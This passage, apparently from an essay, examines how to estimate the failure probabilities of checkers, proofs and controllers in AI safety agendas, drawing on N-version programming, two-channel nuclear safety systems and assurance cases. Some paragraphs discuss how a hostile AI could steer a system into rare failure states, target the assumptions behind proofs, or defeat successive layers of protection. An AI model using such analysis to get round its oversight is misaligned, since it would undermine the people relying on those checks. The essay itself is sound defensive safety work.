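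Even so, a second program usually helped a great deal. The published counts imply that two programs chosen at random would fail together on about 13 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. That is a roughly 50-fold improvement, though it would be nearly 2,000-fold if the programs failed independently.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer keeps only a few digits. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson didn't blame either mistake on the specification. People working separately tend to get the harder parts of a problem wrong.

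Multiplying two programs' overall failure rates can greatly underestimate how often both fail. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Even if their failures on hard inputs are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the overall rates would give one in a million.

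Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, because the experiment covered one problem and its programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of the method objected to the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program because AI has lowered the cost of code. Versions written by one AI model could easily share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students. That is a concern for Philipp's verification farm, where almost all the agents used the same model. Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, as when the false Collatz disproof got past two Lean checkers through unrelated bugs.

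### A component that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is easier to justify when one of the components may have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down a dangerous process. The work grew out of the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and had to work on at least 999 of every 1,000 occasions. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so it was plausible that its design had no faults.

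Let *p*ₐ be the chance that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and *p*ᵦ the chance that the simple channel has any fault. Littlewood and Rushby show that

Pr(both channels fail) ≤ *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ

Both channels can fail on the same occasion only if the complex one fails and the simple one has a fault. Whether the simple channel has a fault is fixed by its design, so knowing this doesn't help predict whether the complex channel will fail on a particular occasion. The probability that the complex channel fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple one has a fault, even if some occasions are harder than others. The calculation cautiously assumes that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

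The channels can still share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for this, so the bound becomes approximately

*C* + *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*ₐ and 10⁻² for *p*ᵦ, which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel can at best halve this total, because *C* accounts for the other half. British nuclear guidance recommends never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for shared causes.

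A machine-checked proof can be good evidence that *p*ᵦ is small, but a valid proof doesn't guarantee perfection, because the specification may be wrong. The two probabilities are also hard to judge separately. If the complex channel fails a test, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so lose confidence in the simple channel too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this problem in a later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

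Some components of the AI agendas could serve as the simple channel, such as a verified certificate checker that runs alongside a large solver, or a device that shuts the tank's valve. A learned world model doesn't qualify, because nobody expects it to be perfect.

### What an attacker does to the estimates

These failure rates describe inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the input. The relevant probability is therefore that of the attacker finding a usable fault, which depends on the attacker's skill and budget as well as on the component.

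In Littlewood and Rushby's example, an attacker who can always make the complex channel fail raises *p*ₐ from 10⁻³ to 1, which raises the product from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². The simple channel's value doesn't change, because an attacker can't exploit a program that has no faults. This is a good reason to want trusted components that are small enough for people to establish that they have no faults. Cutting a component from 100,000 lines to 50,000 probably wouldn't make it small enough.

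Uncertainty about an attacker's strength can also make the failures of two checkers correlated, even if the checkers have nothing in common except the attacker they face. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak attacker finds no bugs, while a strong one has an independent 20% chance of finding a bug in each checker. Each checker then has a 10% chance of being broken. The chance that both are broken is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, which is twice what multiplying the two 10% risks would give.

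The formula for errors per step has a similar weakness. A model may be wrong in only one situation in a thousand during normal operation, but a hostile AI could steer the plant into that situation. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) notes that penetration testers of secure systems target the assumptions behind the proofs because they consider these the most attractive points of attack.

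Estimates can also become outdated quickly. An estimate for Lean's official kernel based on the AI search of March 2026, which found no soundness bug, would have needed several revisions by the end of August.

### Assurance cases as a different way to record trust

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power usually write an assurance case instead of reducing trust to one number. An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system. When the claim is about safety, they also call the argument a safety case.

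In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask the writers of such cases to record "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, and how they dealt with each one. For the acid tank, the claim would be that it never holds more than 100 litres. The evidence would include the proof about the controller and the gauge's calibration records. One defeater is that the gauge may stick. The writers could answer it by adding the monitor that compares readings over time, but the monitor may react too late if the gauge sticks at 90. They would have to fix this or explain why they accept the remaining risk.

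Unlike a line count, an assurance case covers gauges and people as well as code, and gives a reason for trusting each. It also makes a dishonestly short list easier to challenge, because critics can propose defeaters that the case left out. But two assurance cases don't come with a ranking, so a reader has to compare them by judging their arguments.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to score an assurance case by how many defeaters its authors have resolved out of the total, written as 2|3 for two out of three. This score has the same flaw as other counts, since a case with 3|3 looks better than one with 28|30, although the second shows a much more determined search for problems.

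AI developers have adopted the idea, so far in a looser form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. It also criticises alignment safety cases for departing significantly from established practice.

OpenAI's standards have become more demanding. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying a highly capable system. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

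By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed new processes that included safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any single one. These layers help less if a model that can defeat one can also defeat the next, which is the independence problem again.

Outside assessors will examine some of the underlying claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess four, including the claim that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers. A count of trusted lines couldn't express such a claim. A proof-based agenda could use the same format, with the theorem as one piece of evidence and each trusted component as a claim that needs its own support.

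### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The most serious objection to replacing size with failure probabilities is that nobody knows them. Testing can measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000, if the tests resemble real use. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that measuring much lower rates is infeasible, and that experiments can't establish that separate versions of a program fail independently. Rushby cites their calculation that testing whether critical aircraft software is as reliable as required could take 114,000 years.

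Failure probabilities are even harder to estimate for world models and specifications. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a traditional view in safety engineering that no one can give strong assurance for a machine-learned model, because its workings are opaque and tests cover only a fraction of the situations it may face. A definition of harm has no failure rate to measure, because people write it once and may disagree about whether it has failed.

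Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates less arbitrary by having language models play a panel of experts who revise their answers over several rounds. Other people can repeat the procedure, which is an advantage over private judgement. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and simulated experts may share the same blind spots. Barrett and colleagues conclude that quantifying confidence is difficult, though they found that trying to do so improved the argument.

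Even established regulators use failure rates with a weak basis. Rushby writes that the rules for aircraft software set 57 objectives for one level of assurance and 65 for the next. Regulators associate the first level with a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour and, by interpolation, the second with about 10⁻⁷. Rushby asks why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times safer.

The best argument for using estimated probabilities is that a comparison may need only relative weights. Rushby declines to give exact contributions for the hazards of a formal proof, but he ranks them. Errors in turning requirements and assumptions into formal statements come first, followed by gaps in what the proof covers, with an unsound proof tool "a distant third". As a rough budget, he considers 10⁻⁴ achievable for each of the first two and 10⁻⁵ for the third. On those figures, halving the risk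 from the proof tool would reduce the total by about 2%, while halving the risk from incorrect formal statements would reduce it by about 24%. Effort would then be better spent on reviewing the specification than on shrinking the kernel.

These weights come from Rushby's personal experience. He knew of no false theorem from a major proof tool that had reached wider use. Others had found flaws in some of his specifications, though none had invalidated his theorems. He was writing in 2009, before AI could search for soundness bugs, so proof tools probably deserve more weight now if the proofs come from an untrusted AI. He also left out mistakes in the original requirements because they undermine much more than the proof, though he regards them as the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. A comparison of AI agendas would have to include them.

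Audits provide a starting point for estimating the risk that a specification is wrong. One audit found mistakes in 22% of Browning and colleagues' expert-reviewed statements, so anyone who claims a 1% risk for a new and longer specification should explain why its risk is so much lower.

Some comparisons also hold when the estimates are very uncertain. In the invented example, the second agenda's bound is lower whenever the world model's chance of failure is above 0.0099, so the order is the same whether the true figure is 0.05 or 0.5. But if informed estimates ranged from 0.001 to 0.5, the order would be unsettled until somebody narrowed the range, for example by testing the model's predictions.
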